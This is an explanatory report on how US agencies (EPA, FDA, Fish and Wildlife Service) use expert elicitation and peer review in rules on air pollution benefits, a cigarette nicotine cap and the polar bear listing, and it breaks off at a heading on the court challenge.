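In January 2026 news organisations correctly reported that EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The change came in the economic analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines that generate electricity and drive pipelines. EPA (2026) wrote that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing the two pollutants and would quantify only emissions until it had enough confidence in its models. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called this a major break from precedent.

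EPA disputed the suggestion that it had stopped caring about deaths. ABC News (2026) reported that its administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. The turbine analysis lists premature death among the effects of fine particles, but it does not estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent or cause, or put a dollar value on them. It estimates that the effect on nitrogen oxide emissions would range from an increase of 88 tons in one year to a decrease of 296 tons in another, and that industry would save a net total of about $34 million to $87 million over eight years. Because the emissions are in tons and the savings are in dollars, a reader cannot weigh them against each other.

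This rule would change emissions very little, so the omission probably mattered little, but EPA's reasons would apply to every air rule. The agency argued that its past analyses had given the public a "false sense of precision", the phrase the American Bar Association had used against elicitation in 2003. It also criticised its use of a single national value for each ton of pollution, which is a fair objection because that shortcut ignores how many people live downwind. Finally, EPA said it had published point estimates where it should have given ranges or only emissions.

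The elicitations are evidence against that complaint. EPA commissioned them to replace a falsely precise margin of error with a wider one, and its 2006 analysis showed fourteen separate distributions and a tenfold spread in deaths avoided. An agency that wants to avoid overstating what scientists know can publish a wide range. Leaving the benefit blank also hides what scientists do know, including that ten of the twelve experts judged the link between fine particles and deaths at least 90 per cent likely to be causal. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the economics research institute Resources for the Future, likewise called the agency's arguments unsupported and out of step with the best available science.

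EPA's stronger argument is that, as pollution falls, more of the claimed benefits come from places that already meet the standards, where the evidence is thinner. The agency suggested treating benefits above and below the standard separately. The 2006 panel considered low concentrations directly, and its answers support some extra doubt there but not valuing the benefits at zero. Eight experts kept the same slope and range down to 4 micrograms per cubic metre, and only Expert K allowed for a threshold. Their judgments are twenty years old, and a new panel could consider the same question for today's cleaner air.

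EPA has said it will resume valuing these benefits once updated models meet "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). The agency also promised to seek outside review of any new method under OMB's Peer Review Bulletin.

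## What OMB's rules ask of elicited evidence

Two OMB documents govern elicited judgments in federal rules, and EPA invoked one of them when it promised outside review of its next benefit models. Circular A-4 covers how agencies should analyse a rule's costs and benefits, and it recommends elicitation for some of the largest rules. The Peer Review Bulletin sets minimum review requirements for the science that agencies publish. It never mentions elicitation, but its definitions are broad enough to cover most of it.

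### Circular A-4 and rules above $1 billion

The 2003 Circular gives agencies three ways to handle uncertainty. They can describe it in words, change assumptions to see how far the result moves, or run a formal probabilistic analysis that produces a distribution of costs and benefits. Rules with effects above $1 billion a year need the formal analysis. The Circular recommends "expert solicitation", its name for elicitation, to fill gaps in the data. It also warns about inputs that rise and fall together, a problem that NUREG-1150's analysts had faced.

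The Circular gives agencies little instruction on how to question experts. It mentions the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between, but it sets no minimum panel size, interview protocol or rule for combining answers. An agency could therefore arguably comply by polling three consultants by email.

The American Bar Association's warning about false precision matters most for rules above the $1 billion threshold, where an agency must produce a probability distribution and cannot just describe its uncertainty in words. A panel of experts will nearly always supply a distribution if asked. The Circular does let an agency facing very great scientific uncertainty present a few plausible scenarios without probabilities, but the agency itself decides when the science is that poor, and officials who already have a panel's numbers have little reason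 to concede it. The National Academies' condition that readers be able to tell experts' numbers from data lets a sceptic set those numbers aside but does not improve them.

The 2003 text is in force. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but in Executive Order 14192 the White House (2025) told OMB's director to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in a memorandum of 12 February 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further revision through June 2026.

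### Where elicitation falls under the Peer Review Bulletin

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires agencies to have qualified specialists review influential scientific information before publishing it. Information is influential if it will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The agency chooses the form of review for most such work, but stricter rules apply to a "highly influential scientific assessment".

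OMB defined a scientific assessment as an evaluation of a body of knowledge that typically combines data, models and assumptions, or "applies best professional judgment to bridge uncertainties in the available information". The quoted phrase nearly describes elicitation. The definition also lists health, safety and ecological risk assessments, so it would cover a study like NUREG-1150.

An assessment is highly influential if the agency or the head of OIRA determines that it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest across agencies. OMB first proposed a threshold of $100 million but raised it after commenters complained that the category was too wide. Elicited evidence can qualify even when no large sum is at stake because, as OMB explained, the approach may be novel as well as the findings.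 An agency that elicits a quantity for the first time would therefore find it hard to call the work routine.

Under either level of review, nobody who helped produce the work may review it, so the panel members and interviewers cannot. For highly influential assessments, the agency also cannot use its own scientists, except outsiders it hires only for the review, and it must avoid using the same reviewers repeatedly unless it cannot find their expertise elsewhere. It must give reviewers enough information about the data and models to understand the main findings. It must then publish the reviewers' instructions, names and report, with a written reply that explains where it disagrees.

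OMB also distinguished science from policy. Reviewers can separate facts from professional judgments and say whether the judgments are reasonable, but the agency decides how much uncertainty or precaution is acceptable. In the pipe-break study, for example, reviewers could assess whether a panelist's reasons supported a frequency, but the NRC had to decide whether one break in 100,000 reactor-years was a tolerable threshold.

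Several exemptions matter for elicitation, and what a set of judgments needs depends on how the agency uses it.

| How the agency uses the judgments | What the Bulletin requires |
|---|---|
| In a scientific assessment that is novel or could have an impact above $500 million in a year | Strict review |
| In other influential scientific information | Review in a form the agency chooses |
| In a regulatory impact analysis | Review of the underlying data and formal models, but not of the analysis itself |
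| In a licence or permit decision | None, unless the agency finds review practical and the work novel or precedent-setting |
| In an urgent health or safety notice | None |
| As an individual's opinion, clearly labelled as such | None |

OMB exempted impact analyses from the Bulletin after agencies said that including them would cause difficulties. OMB's *Summary of Public and Agency Comments on Proposed Bulletin* (2004) explains that Circular A-4 already sets standards for these analyses and OIRA reviews them, so the Bulletin covers only their models and data. Experts' distributions for the link between particles and deaths seem to be covered, since they are inputs that the agency commissioned, but OMB did not say whether an elicited probability counts as data.

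The exclusion for opinions gives agencies an incentive to present experts' answers as personal opinions. An agency that follows the Academies' advice and prints twelve experts' answers separately could argue that they need no review. The argument weakens once the agency calculates benefits from those answers or bases a finding on them, because they are then part of its own analysis. Similarly, a university's survey of experts needs no review under the Bulletin while it remains the university's own work, but an agency that adopts its results as the basis for an official finding has to review them if they are influential.

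Licensing is the largest gap in the review requirement, but the exemption applies only to an estimate's use in licensing. If an agency later relied on DOE's volcano estimate in a general rule, the estimate would need review then.

Nobody can sue an agency for breaking these rules. OMB made this explicit after commenters worried that the first draft would allow new lawsuits, and added that the Bulletin does not affect existing rights to sue. However, an agency must discuss the reviewers' report in the preamble to any related rule, include it in the administrative record, and certify there that it complied with the Bulletin. Anyone who challenges the rule on other grounds can then quote the reviewers' objections from that record in court.

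OMB advised agencies to seek review early, ideally before investing in a model or announcing regulatory options. This advice suits elicitation especially well because, after a critical review, reconvening the experts to answer a revised question is harder than rerunning a calculation.

### The 2004 review of EPA's pilot

EPA had RTI International, a research institute, recruit peer reviewers for the five-expert pilot, one of its two elicitation studies of fine particles. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield 2004) summarises letters from Douglas Crawford-Brown of the University of North Carolina, Christopher Frey, Granger Morgan and David Stieb. EPA asked the reviewers how the study compared with best practice, how to combine the experts' answers and how to improve future studies. It wanted comments on the findings only where the method had influenced them.

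The reviewers thought the study defensible, at least as a first step. Crawford-Brown wrote that he would not have been surprised to see it used as the basis for a benefits analysis. The reviewers also made three substantial criticisms. Industrial Economics wrote the reply, and Conner (2004) endorsed it on EPA's behalf in *Response to Peer Review of An Expert Judgment Assessment*.

One criticism was that some experts had given their central estimate before the extremes, which invites anchoring and ranges that are too narrow. Industrial Economics answered that its protocol began with the extremes, but some experts were uncomfortable with this and preferred to start in the middle. The pilot had given experts a probability and asked for a value, such as the effect size that they thought the true effect had only a 5 per cent chance of falling below. Two reviewers suggested giving experts a value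 instead, such as 0.5 per cent, and asking how likely the true effect was to fall below it. The firm promised to reconsider, but the 2006 experts still gave values for fixed percentiles.

The firm readily accepted a second criticism, the lack of contact between the experts, which the full study's workshops put right.

The third criticism was of how the pilot's analysts combined the experts' answers, which was to average them percentile by percentile. If one expert is sure that the effect lies between 0 and 0.2 per cent, and another is sure that it lies between 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, this method averages the two low ends and the two high ends to give a combined range of 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Both experts consider that range impossible, and it is no wider than either expert's own. Frey pointed out that this method treats the experts' distributions as perfectly correlated. He and Crawford-Brown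 preferred to average the probabilities, which here puts half the weight on each expert's range and none in between. Both methods give a mean of 0.6 per cent, but only the second shows that the experts disagree.

Morgan preferred to run the analysis once for each expert rather than combine their answers. Industrial Economics replied that it had included the combined distribution only as an illustration and that EPA had kept the experts separate until the last step of its diesel analysis.

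The reviewers and Industrial Economics agreed too readily on how to weight the experts' judgments. EPA had considered testing the experts on seed questions but could not devise a suitable one. The reviewers preferred equal weights and were sceptical of the alternatives, and Industrial Economics wrote that it fully supported them in rejecting weights based on an initial calibration. That seems inconsistent with the firm's earlier advice to look into seed questions, since the scores can be useful even if they aren't used to set weights.

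### The 2006 review of the full study

Six specialists reviewed the twelve-expert study. Crawford-Brown, Morgan and Stieb returned, and John Evans, Warner North and Thomas Wallsten joined them. Mansfield and Patil (2006), in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, reported that all six praised the study. The reviewers thought it followed best practice and could serve as a model for other parts of the agency. Evans called it "absolutely first rate" and far better than any earlier analysis of uncertainty about particle deaths.

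Crawford-Brown and North wanted the panel to include someone known for doubting that particles cause deaths. The selection process had started with published authors, and Crawford-Brown noted that studies finding no effect are less likely to be published, so it may have missed researchers with negative results. Later evidence gives this some support, since most of the panel's medians proved high, but the panel's reliance on the Los Angeles findings could also explain that.

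Several reviewers thought the question about causation had confused the experts, who could either include their doubts in the percentiles or state them separately. Stieb argued that the panel had interpreted the two parts inconsistently, and Morgan was unsure that the experts had understood how to combine them. Crawford-Brown suspected that some had answered a different question, whether particles kill at some concentration, however high. If so, their probabilities were too high for the air Americans breathe. He suggested asking each expert how confident they were at a series of concentrations. Evans would rather not have split the question, while Wallsten thought the main question about deaths was too complex for anyone to judge carefully in one step.

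Crawford-Brown was also surprised that the experts' ranges were only slightly wider than the margins of error in the original studies. He thought experts tend to stay close to published intervals and proposed showing them historical cases in which later measurements fell outside earlier intervals. The later, larger studies did not support this concern, at least for the size of the effect.

North and Crawford-Brown objected to relying on elicitation alone. Crawford-Brown did not generally consider subjective judgment a proper sole basis for describing uncertainty, and North worried that readers would take the results out of context and forget they were only judgments. EPA partly addressed both concerns by printing the experts' results beside those of the two cohort studies.

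### How much assurance the reviews gave

Both reviews tested the procedure. The charge in 2006 was to assess whether EPA had used best practices and whether the report described the interviews accurately. No reviewer had to decide whether 1 per cent was a better estimate than 0.6, and the Bulletin does not require that judgement. A favourable review of an elicitation is therefore evidence that the analysts questioned the experts well and reported the answers honestly, but only weak evidence that the answers are right, because a careful procedure can still record a mistake that the whole panel shares.

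The reviews also came late. EPA published the diesel analysis that used the pilot's numbers in May 2004. Crawford-Brown had sent his letter by 10 May, but RTI's summary is dated 30 July. In 2006 the reviewers received a draft dated 25 August and had until 13 September to respond. Evans, who had been ill, signed his letter on 20 September, and EPA issued both the final report and the new particle standards the next day. RTI's summary followed on 29 September. This was far from the early review OMB recommended, but the delay did less harm than it might have, because EPA could not legally base the standards on the benefit estimates and the pilot review had come in time to improve the design of the full study.

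The review was also weak on independence. Evans disclosed that he had supervised the doctorate of Katherine Walker, who conducted the interviews, had consulted for Industrial Economics and had recruited its former president to Harvard. He had also sat on the Academies committee that urged EPA to improve its treatment of uncertainty. These ties did not make him a producer of the study, so he passed the Bulletin's basic test, but the Bulletin directs agencies to examine such ties. The other five reviewers also praised the work, so his letter did not decide the verdict. Half the reviewers had served before, which the strict rules discourage, but this allowed Crawford-Brown to confirm that EPA had dealt with his earlier objections. Independent reviewers are generally hard to find because few people know elicitation well enough to review it, and many of them have worked together.

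EPA's Science Advisory Board had also reviewed the pilot, and its concerns helped persuade the agency to replace separate questions about long-term and short-term exposure with a single question. In 2010 the board reviewed the draft of the task force's White Paper on elicitation across the agency, and EPA published the final version in 2011.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on how agencies conduct and use research. It lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, scepticism about its own assumptions, hypotheses that evidence could refute, and unbiased peer review. In June 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance for agencies on applying these principles. The Bulletin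 remained in use alongside them, as EPA's promise of review in January 2026 shows.

Reproducibility is the hardest of these demands for elicited evidence to meet. The arithmetic is the easiest part to reproduce, since anyone can recalculate the result if an agency publishes each expert's answers and the rule for combining them. Even this can fail. In 2006 Stieb could not reproduce some of the numerical estimates from the interview summaries, and the Kouts committee had met similar trouble with NUREG-1150.

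A second panel may also answer differently, as EPA's did in 2006, though DOE's second volcano study produced results close to those of its first. An opponent of a rule could cite the EPA case to argue that elicited numbers are not reproducible. The agency's best reply would be that elicitation measures expert opinion at a given date, so its results should change when the evidence does. That reply is weaker if the agency cannot separate the effects of new evidence from those of a change of experts. It could do so by putting the same questions to two panels at once, at roughly double the cost.

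Elicitation is better suited to meeting the order's requirements on uncertainty. Agency staff must document the uncertainties in the science they use, including how those uncertainties carry through any models. A panel's distributions serve that purpose if the analysts carry them through to the final result, which NUREG-1150's team did only in part.

The order also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent to the action. It gives no figure for "highly unlikely". A strict reading could include every severe reactor accident and large pipe break, which the NRC regulates because the harm would be so great. The exception for pertinent scenarios probably covers these cases, but an agency that uses it will have to explain why a rare event deserves attention. A small elicited probability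 can be cited for or against that explanation, since it shows that the event is possible but improbable.

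## Nicotine: FDA's elicitation on an untried product standard

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed capping the nicotine in cigarettes, which no country had done. FDA's panel had to predict how millions of smokers would react to a change that none of them had experienced, whereas EPA's particle panels had judged an effect that researchers had already measured several times.

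FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) would allow at most 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco. *Gone in a Puff of Smoke?* (Petrikovsky, Gaulkin and Clissold, 2025) describes this as a cut of "nearly 2500%", which presumably means that ordinary cigarettes contain about 25 times as much. The cap would cover cigarettes, loose tobacco for rolling, pipe tobacco and most cigars, but not e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches, chewing tobacco or hookah. Smoke, rather than nicotine itself, causes the diseases of smoking, but addiction to nicotine keeps people inhaling it.

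### What the trials could show

Researchers had tested low-nicotine cigarettes in many trials. Decades earlier, smokers of "light" cigarettes had drawn in as much nicotine as before by blocking the ventilation holes with their fingers. Low-nicotine cigarettes contain too little nicotine for that to work. According to FDA's *Methodological Approach to Modeling the Potential Impact of a Nicotine Product Standard* (2023), trial participants sometimes smoked harder at first, but only briefly, and in several trials they smoked fewer cigarettes a day. Among people who wanted to quit, success rates were at least similar to those with nicotine patches and lozenges. But two trials from 2019 found that switching to low-nicotine cigarettes did not lead people to quit smoking completely.

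The trials were a limited guide to the cap's effects because participants could still buy ordinary cigarettes, and most did. Chemical tests showed that at least 60 per cent of those assigned to low-nicotine cigarettes in one trial, and 78 per cent in another, had also smoked their usual kind. They could not do so legally under a cap. The trials of existing smokers also could not show how many teenagers would take up a less addictive cigarette, or how many would choose an e-cigarette instead.

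### Seven experts, asked twice

In 2015, FDA hired Industrial Economics, which had run EPA's particle studies, to elicit the missing numbers from experts. The firm searched the literature on tobacco science and policy, ranked the authors by how often other researchers cited them, and recruited eight in that order. All had to certify that they had no conflict of interest. In 2018, as FDA began work on a possible rule, the firm invited them back. One had retired, and the other seven agreed. The seven worked at universities or a cancer centre, three of them in Canada.

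The firm asked each expert to estimate five quantities, for the cap's first year and then for each later year:

- the share of smokers who would quit cigarettes;
- the share of those quitters who would switch to a product outside the cap;
- the share of continuing smokers who would add such a product;
- the fall in the number of people who start smoking;
- the share of those deterred from smoking who would take up another product instead.

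Experts gave their minimum and maximum estimates first, then worked inward to the median, an order meant to prevent anchoring. After the online interviews, Industrial Economics sent each expert a summary, queried answers that looked inconsistent, and accepted revisions. FDA received the estimates without the experts' names.

The firm also told the experts not to look at their 2015 answers, again to avoid anchoring. But the 2018 workshop discussed a recent FDA paper whose projections were based on those answers, which weakened the precaution. The 2018 round also left out the meeting that followed the 2015 interviews, where the panel compared estimates. After that meeting, six of the eight experts had changed theirs.

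The experts were more optimistic the second time. The average of their median estimates rose from 25 to 36 per cent for first-year quitting and from 46 to 63 per cent for the reduction in new smokers. The panel was nearly the same, so changes in membership explain little of the shift. FDA suggested that the experts' opinion of e-cigarettes as a substitute for cigarettes had changed.

The experts were divided, which the averages do not show. The table gives the 2018 medians, with the 5th to 95th percentile range for first-year quitting. The fourth column shows how many of 100 smokers would remain smokers after five years, calculated from the medians and ignoring deaths and new smokers.

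| Expert | Quit in first year | Quit in each later year | Still smoking after five years, of 100 | Fall in new smokers, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (25 to 75%) | 50% | 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 10% (6 to 20%) | 15% | 47 | 25% |
| 3 | 6.5% (4 to 9.5%) | 5% | 76 | 50% |
| 4 | 47.5% (25 to 65%) | 47.5% | 4 | 72.5% |
| 5 | 60% (30 to 80%) | 50% | 3 | 80% |
| 6 | 28.5% (7 to 53.5%) | 18.5% | 32 | 70% |
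| 7 | 50% (20 to 80%) | 50% | 3 | 75% |

Four experts thought the cap would nearly end smoking among current smokers within five years. Expert 3 expected little change. The highest first-year quitting rate Expert 3 thought possible was 10 per cent, half the lowest that Experts 1, 4 and 5 thought possible. FDA assumes that 3.2 to 9.9 per cent of smokers would quit each year without a cap, depending on age and sex, so Expert 3's maximum was about the rate FDA already assumes for some groups. Only Expert 6 gave a median near the panel's average of 36 per cent.

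The experts agreed more about how many quitters would switch to another nicotine product. Six of the seven thought at least half would, mostly to e-cigarettes, and Expert 7 thought a quarter would. They disagreed widely about young people. Expert 7 thought 10 per cent of those the cap deterred from smoking would take up another nicotine product, and Experts 3 and 5 thought 80 per cent would.

### From five answers to millions of deaths

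FDA's model divides the US population by age, sex and tobacco use, and moves people between groups one year at a time. It first projects the population to 2100 without the cap, using survey data on how many people start, quit and switch. It then repeats the projection with a cap from 2027, replacing the usual rates with an expert's answers. The difference between the two projections is the estimated effect of the cap. To be cautious, FDA ignored any health gains in the first three years.

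The analysts ran the model 1,000 times for each expert, drawing values from that expert's distributions, and pooled all 7,000 results. This gave every expert equal weight and preserved their disagreement until the end.

| Projected effect of the cap | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who quit within one year | 12.9 million | 0.8 to 24.8 million |
| Extra people who quit within five years | 19.5 million | 2.0 to 21.4 million |
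| Deaths avoided by 2060 | 1.8 million | 0.4 to 2.0 million |
| Deaths avoided by 2100 | 4.3 million | 1.6 to 4.6 million |
| People who never start smoking, by 2100 | 47.6 million | 12.6 to 64.1 million |

The median for deaths avoided is close to the top of its range because the benefit has a ceiling. Once nearly everyone has stopped smoking, a higher quitting rate saves few additional lives. The four optimistic experts supplied more than half the runs, so the median falls near that ceiling, while the low end mostly reflects the estimates of Experts 2 and 3. If the firm had recruited one or two more experts with views like those of Experts 2 and 3, the headline figures would have been lower.

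The long-run result also depends on the questions' assumption that quitting rates stay constant. Each expert gave a single rate for all later years, and the model applies it every year to whoever still smokes. Smokers who find quitting easiest are likely to quit first, so the rate might fall over time, but an expert could allow for this only by giving a lower single rate. With constant rates, the median projection is that 0.2 per cent of adults will smoke by 2050, against 5.3 per cent without the cap.

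FDA's estimate of deaths avoided depended on smoking data as well as the experts' answers. The 2018 answers were more optimistic than those of 2015, but the estimate for the cap's first fifty years fell from 4.2 million to 2.9 million. FDA attributed the drop largely to newer data showing that fewer people smoked, or would start smoking, even without a cap.

### How much of the benefit rests on the panel

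Practically all of the benefit FDA estimated for the nicotine cap depends on the expert panel's answers. FDA put the benefits to society at more than $1.1 trillion a year over the first forty years, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. Those benefits arise only if the cap leads people to smoke less, and the panel estimated how much less. FDA also calculated the deaths avoided from second-hand smoke, house fires, cigars and pipes by scaling the model's result for cigarettes, so an error in the experts' answers would affect those figures too.

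Unlike EPA with fine particles, FDA had no estimate from studies to compare with the panel's. The panel's estimates also carry legal weight, unlike EPA's benefit estimates. Congress lets FDA set a tobacco standard only if it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and it told the agency to consider whether users would quit and non-users would start, which is nearly the same question the panel was answering.

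The closest thing to a check was a run in which the analysts replaced the panel's quitting rates with double the ordinary rates, or 6.4 to 19.8 per cent a year. They called this an estimate from clinical studies, but the doubling came from a review of nicotine gum, sprays and similar aids, which had raised quitting by 1.5 to 2.5 times. Low-nicotine cigarettes seemed to work about as well. The doubled rates are much closer to the answers of Experts 2, 3 and 6 than to the other four experts' answers. FDA reported that the projected health gains fell within the range from the panel's answers, but its table of alternative runs has no figures for this one. The run also kept the panel's answers to the other four questions, so it was not an independent estimate.

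FDA argued for using the experts' estimates because the trials almost certainly understate quitting, since participants could easily get ordinary cigarettes. That is a good reason to assume more quitting than the trials found, but it does not show how much more, and the experts' median estimates of first-year quitting differed by a factor of nine.

### Smuggling, which the panel did not estimate

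An illegal market in ordinary cigarettes is the most obvious way the cap could fail, but the experts' answers assumed that sellers would comply. The analysts tested smuggling separately, supposing that 3.8, 5.9 or 21 per cent of the smokers expected to quit would buy illegal cigarettes instead. The lowest figure was an estimate of the existing illicit trade, and the middle one was the share of smokers in a survey who had last bought cigarettes in a low-tax area. The highest came from trials in which people given low-nicotine cigarettes were 21 percentage points more likely to smoke other cigarettes than people given ordinary ones. For young people who would otherwise have started smoking, the analysts used figures from a separate elicitation about a ban on menthol cigarettes.

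Even the highest figures reduced the median estimate of deaths avoided by 2100 only from 4.3 to 4.2 million, though the low end fell from 1.6 to 0.9 million. The median changed little partly because the analysts reduced each year's quitting rate by 21 per cent, so a smoker who turns to the illegal market one year may still quit the next. With Expert 1's rate of 50 per cent, about 8 of 100 smokers would still be smoking after five years instead of 3. An illegal market that kept its customers would lower the estimate more. FDA called 21 per cent a highly unlikely upper limit, yet it also cited later surveys in which 19 to 36 per cent of smokers said they might be interested in buying illegal cigarettes. Interest is a weak guide to what people would do, but these figures do not make 21 per cent look extreme.

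### What the reviewers thought

FDA's *Peer Review Plan* provisionally classified the model as a highly influential scientific assessment, the strictest category in the Peer Review Bulletin. *External Letter Peer Review of FDA’s Methodological Approach* (2023), by ICF, the contractor that ran the review, collects letters from four specialists: David Levy, David Mendez, Rafael Meza and Andrea Villanti. It labels their comments A to D.

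All four reviewers approved of the model's structure, and Reviewers A and B also accepted the elicited inputs. Reviewer C objected that 2018 was too early, because smoking among young adults had since dropped sharply and e-cigarette use had surged and then declined. Reviewer D called the elicitation the weakest part of the analysis and was troubled that the experts differed so much and had changed their minds since 2015. The reviewer accepted that there might be no better method but added that "sometimes, the best might not be good enough", and wanted FDA to build the trial results formally into the estimate.

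Reviewer D also found that the final range is too narrow if the analysts draw the values for quitting and new smokers independently. An expert who imagines the cap working badly would probably expect both little quitting and little drop in new smokers, but independent draws often pair a bad result on one with a good result on the other.

FDA published the revised document in November 2023. The analysts had added runs with less smoking in the baseline, updated the data on switching, and summarised research published since 2018, which they thought supported the panel. They acknowledged that the estimates were "ultimately subjective and presumably somewhat imperfect", but they kept the 2018 answers as the main inputs and left the trial-based rates as a side calculation. The analysts grouped each expert's answers together, but the final document describes no correlation between one expert's answers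 to different questions, so Reviewer D's objection still seems to apply.

Reviewers Levy and Meza had co-written the study that supplied the model's switching rates, and Levy had led the menthol elicitation that the analysts drew on. Neither had taken part in the nicotine elicitation, the input that most needed an outside opinion.

### Where the proposal stands

FDA issued the proposal in the last week of the Biden administration and took comments until September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* reported that large tobacco companies opposed it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, stressed in *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA’s Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) that FDA itself predicted small farms and manufacturers would have to close or move into other work.

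Glantz and colleagues (2025) argued in *FDA's product standard setting a maximum level of nicotine should be expanded* that the cap should also cover e-cigarettes and pouches. With that change, FDA would need to repeat the elicitation, because the experts had assumed that smokers could switch to products outside the cap.

An agency normally answers comments when it issues a final rule, which FDA has apparently not yet done. In early 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. FDA-2024-N-5471*, a third-party list of Federal Register documents, showed only the proposal, with no final rule or withdrawal.

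FDA has since turned to the alternatives. In May 2026 it loosened its policy on unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, which surprised senior officials in its own tobacco centre (AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026)). *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that hundreds more such products could reach the market. In September FDA (2026) said it would also consider changing its rules for approving new tobacco products.

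These changes make the 2018 answers harder to use. The panel did not consider pouches or heated tobacco, which companies were not then selling in the United States. More alternatives could help smokers leave cigarettes under a cap, but they could also draw smokers away without one, leaving fewer deaths for the cap to prevent. When the analysts doubled the ordinary rate of switching, the median estimate of deaths avoided by 2100 fell only to 4.2 million. That run still used the panel's 2018 predictions of how people would respond to the cap.

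## Polar bears: judgment-based extinction forecasts in court

No court has examined the FDA panel's answers because the agency has not issued a final nicotine rule. But courts have examined the evidence behind the government's 2008 decision to protect the polar bear, which included a model built on one specialist's probabilities. OMB's Peer Review Bulletin creates no right to sue, so challengers contested that evidence under the Endangered Species Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules.

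### Why a listing needs a forecast

The Endangered Species Act protects a species once the government issues a rule listing it as endangered or threatened. A species is endangered if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and threatened if it is likely to become endangered within the "foreseeable future". The listing agency must decide solely on the best scientific and commercial data available, so it cannot consider cost.

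Biologists can count bears and measure ice, but they cannot measure whether a species will be close to extinction several decades from now. In 2008, about 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears still occupied the species' whole historical range. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2011), reported that two of the 19 populations were growing, six were stable, five were shrinking, and there was too little data to judge the other six. The case for listing therefore depended on the future of the sea ice from which the bears hunt seals.

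The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened in its *Determination of Threatened Status for the Polar Bear* (2008). It chose 45 years as the foreseeable future because climate models agreed fairly well until mid-century and diverged after that.

### One expert and 1,667 probabilities

The Service had asked the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, to forecast what would happen to the bears. Amstrup, Marcot and Douglas (2008) described the resulting model in *A Bayesian Network Modeling Approach to Forecasting the 21st Century Worldwide Status*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a small number of possible states. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states, given the states of the variables that feed into it.

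Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert thinks bears have a 90 per cent chance of disappearing from a region if they lose most of their habitat and a 30 per cent chance if they lose a little. If the ice forecasts imply an 80 per cent chance of the large loss and a 20 per cent chance of the small one, the network gives

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

or a 78 per cent chance that the bears disappear. The real network repeated this kind of calculation across 38 variables and 44 links, using 1,667 probabilities.

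Steven Amstrup, a USGS polar bear biologist and the lead author, designed the network and supplied its probability tables. Bruce Marcot of the U.S. Forest Service questioned him and helped him structure his knowledge, much as a normative expert would. Ten climate models provided the sea ice projections. Amstrup also judged how hunting, pollution, shipping, disease and other pressures would change.

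The elicitation was limited. Amstrup was the only expert, a co-author interviewed him, and the probabilities had no uncertainty ranges. The team ran the network forwards and backwards to check whether it behaved as polar bear specialists would expect. This can catch a mistake in a table, but it cannot show whether the specialists' expectations are right.

In the results for four regions, "extinct" meant that a region had no bears left or so few that the population was close to vanishing.

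| Region | Bears in the region, roughly | Chance of "extinct" by mid-century | Range using the climate models with least and most ice | Chance of "extinct" by the 2090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ice (Hudson Bay and nearby) | 7,500 | 77% | 54 to 77% | 88% |
| Polar basin, where ice drifts away from shore | 8,500 | 80% | 80 to 87% | 84% |
| Polar basin, where drifting ice collects | 2,400 | 35% | 38 to 47% | 77% |
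| Canadian Arctic islands | 5,000 | 11% | 8 to 11% | 41% |

The first two regions held about two-thirds of the world's polar bears. The main estimates use the average ice projection of the ten climate models. In the region where drifting ice collects, that average gave a slightly lower chance of extinction than either the model with the least ice or the one with the most. The ranges in the table reflect only differences between climate models, not uncertainty about Amstrup's own probabilities, which were the part of the model that most needed another expert's judgment.

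Amstrup and colleagues reported their results to a hundredth of a percentage point but warned readers not to treat them as absolute measures of certainty and to look instead at their general direction and size. They called the network a first-generation model and expected that adding other experts would not fundamentally change the outlook.

They had some grounds for that confidence. Sea-ice variables accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the overall outcome. When the team assumed complete ignorance about food, disease, pollution and the other pressures, projected ice loss still led to much the same forecasts. Qualitatively different forecasts would have required more ice than even the most optimistic climate model projected. But these tests varied the inputs and kept Amstrup's probability tables, so they could not show what another biologist would have concluded about how bears respond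 to losing ice.

### How much the Service relied on the network

The Service gave the network little weight. It called the model an "alpha" prototype that needed further development, and used it only to confirm the general direction and magnitude of trends it had already forecast from other evidence. The listing rested on the claims that polar bears depend on sea ice, that the ice is shrinking, and that climate change will keep shrinking it enough to endanger them. Field studies supported the link between ice and bears. In western Hudson Bay, for example, the bears had become thinner over three decades and their number had fallen by about 22 per cent.

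In comments on the draft rule, USGS complained that the Service had not clearly connected the models' forecasts to its finding. It also pointed out that extinction within the foreseeable future was the most likely outcome in the network's forecasts for two regions. The Service nevertheless listed the bear as threatened rather than endangered.

### The challenge and the two rulings

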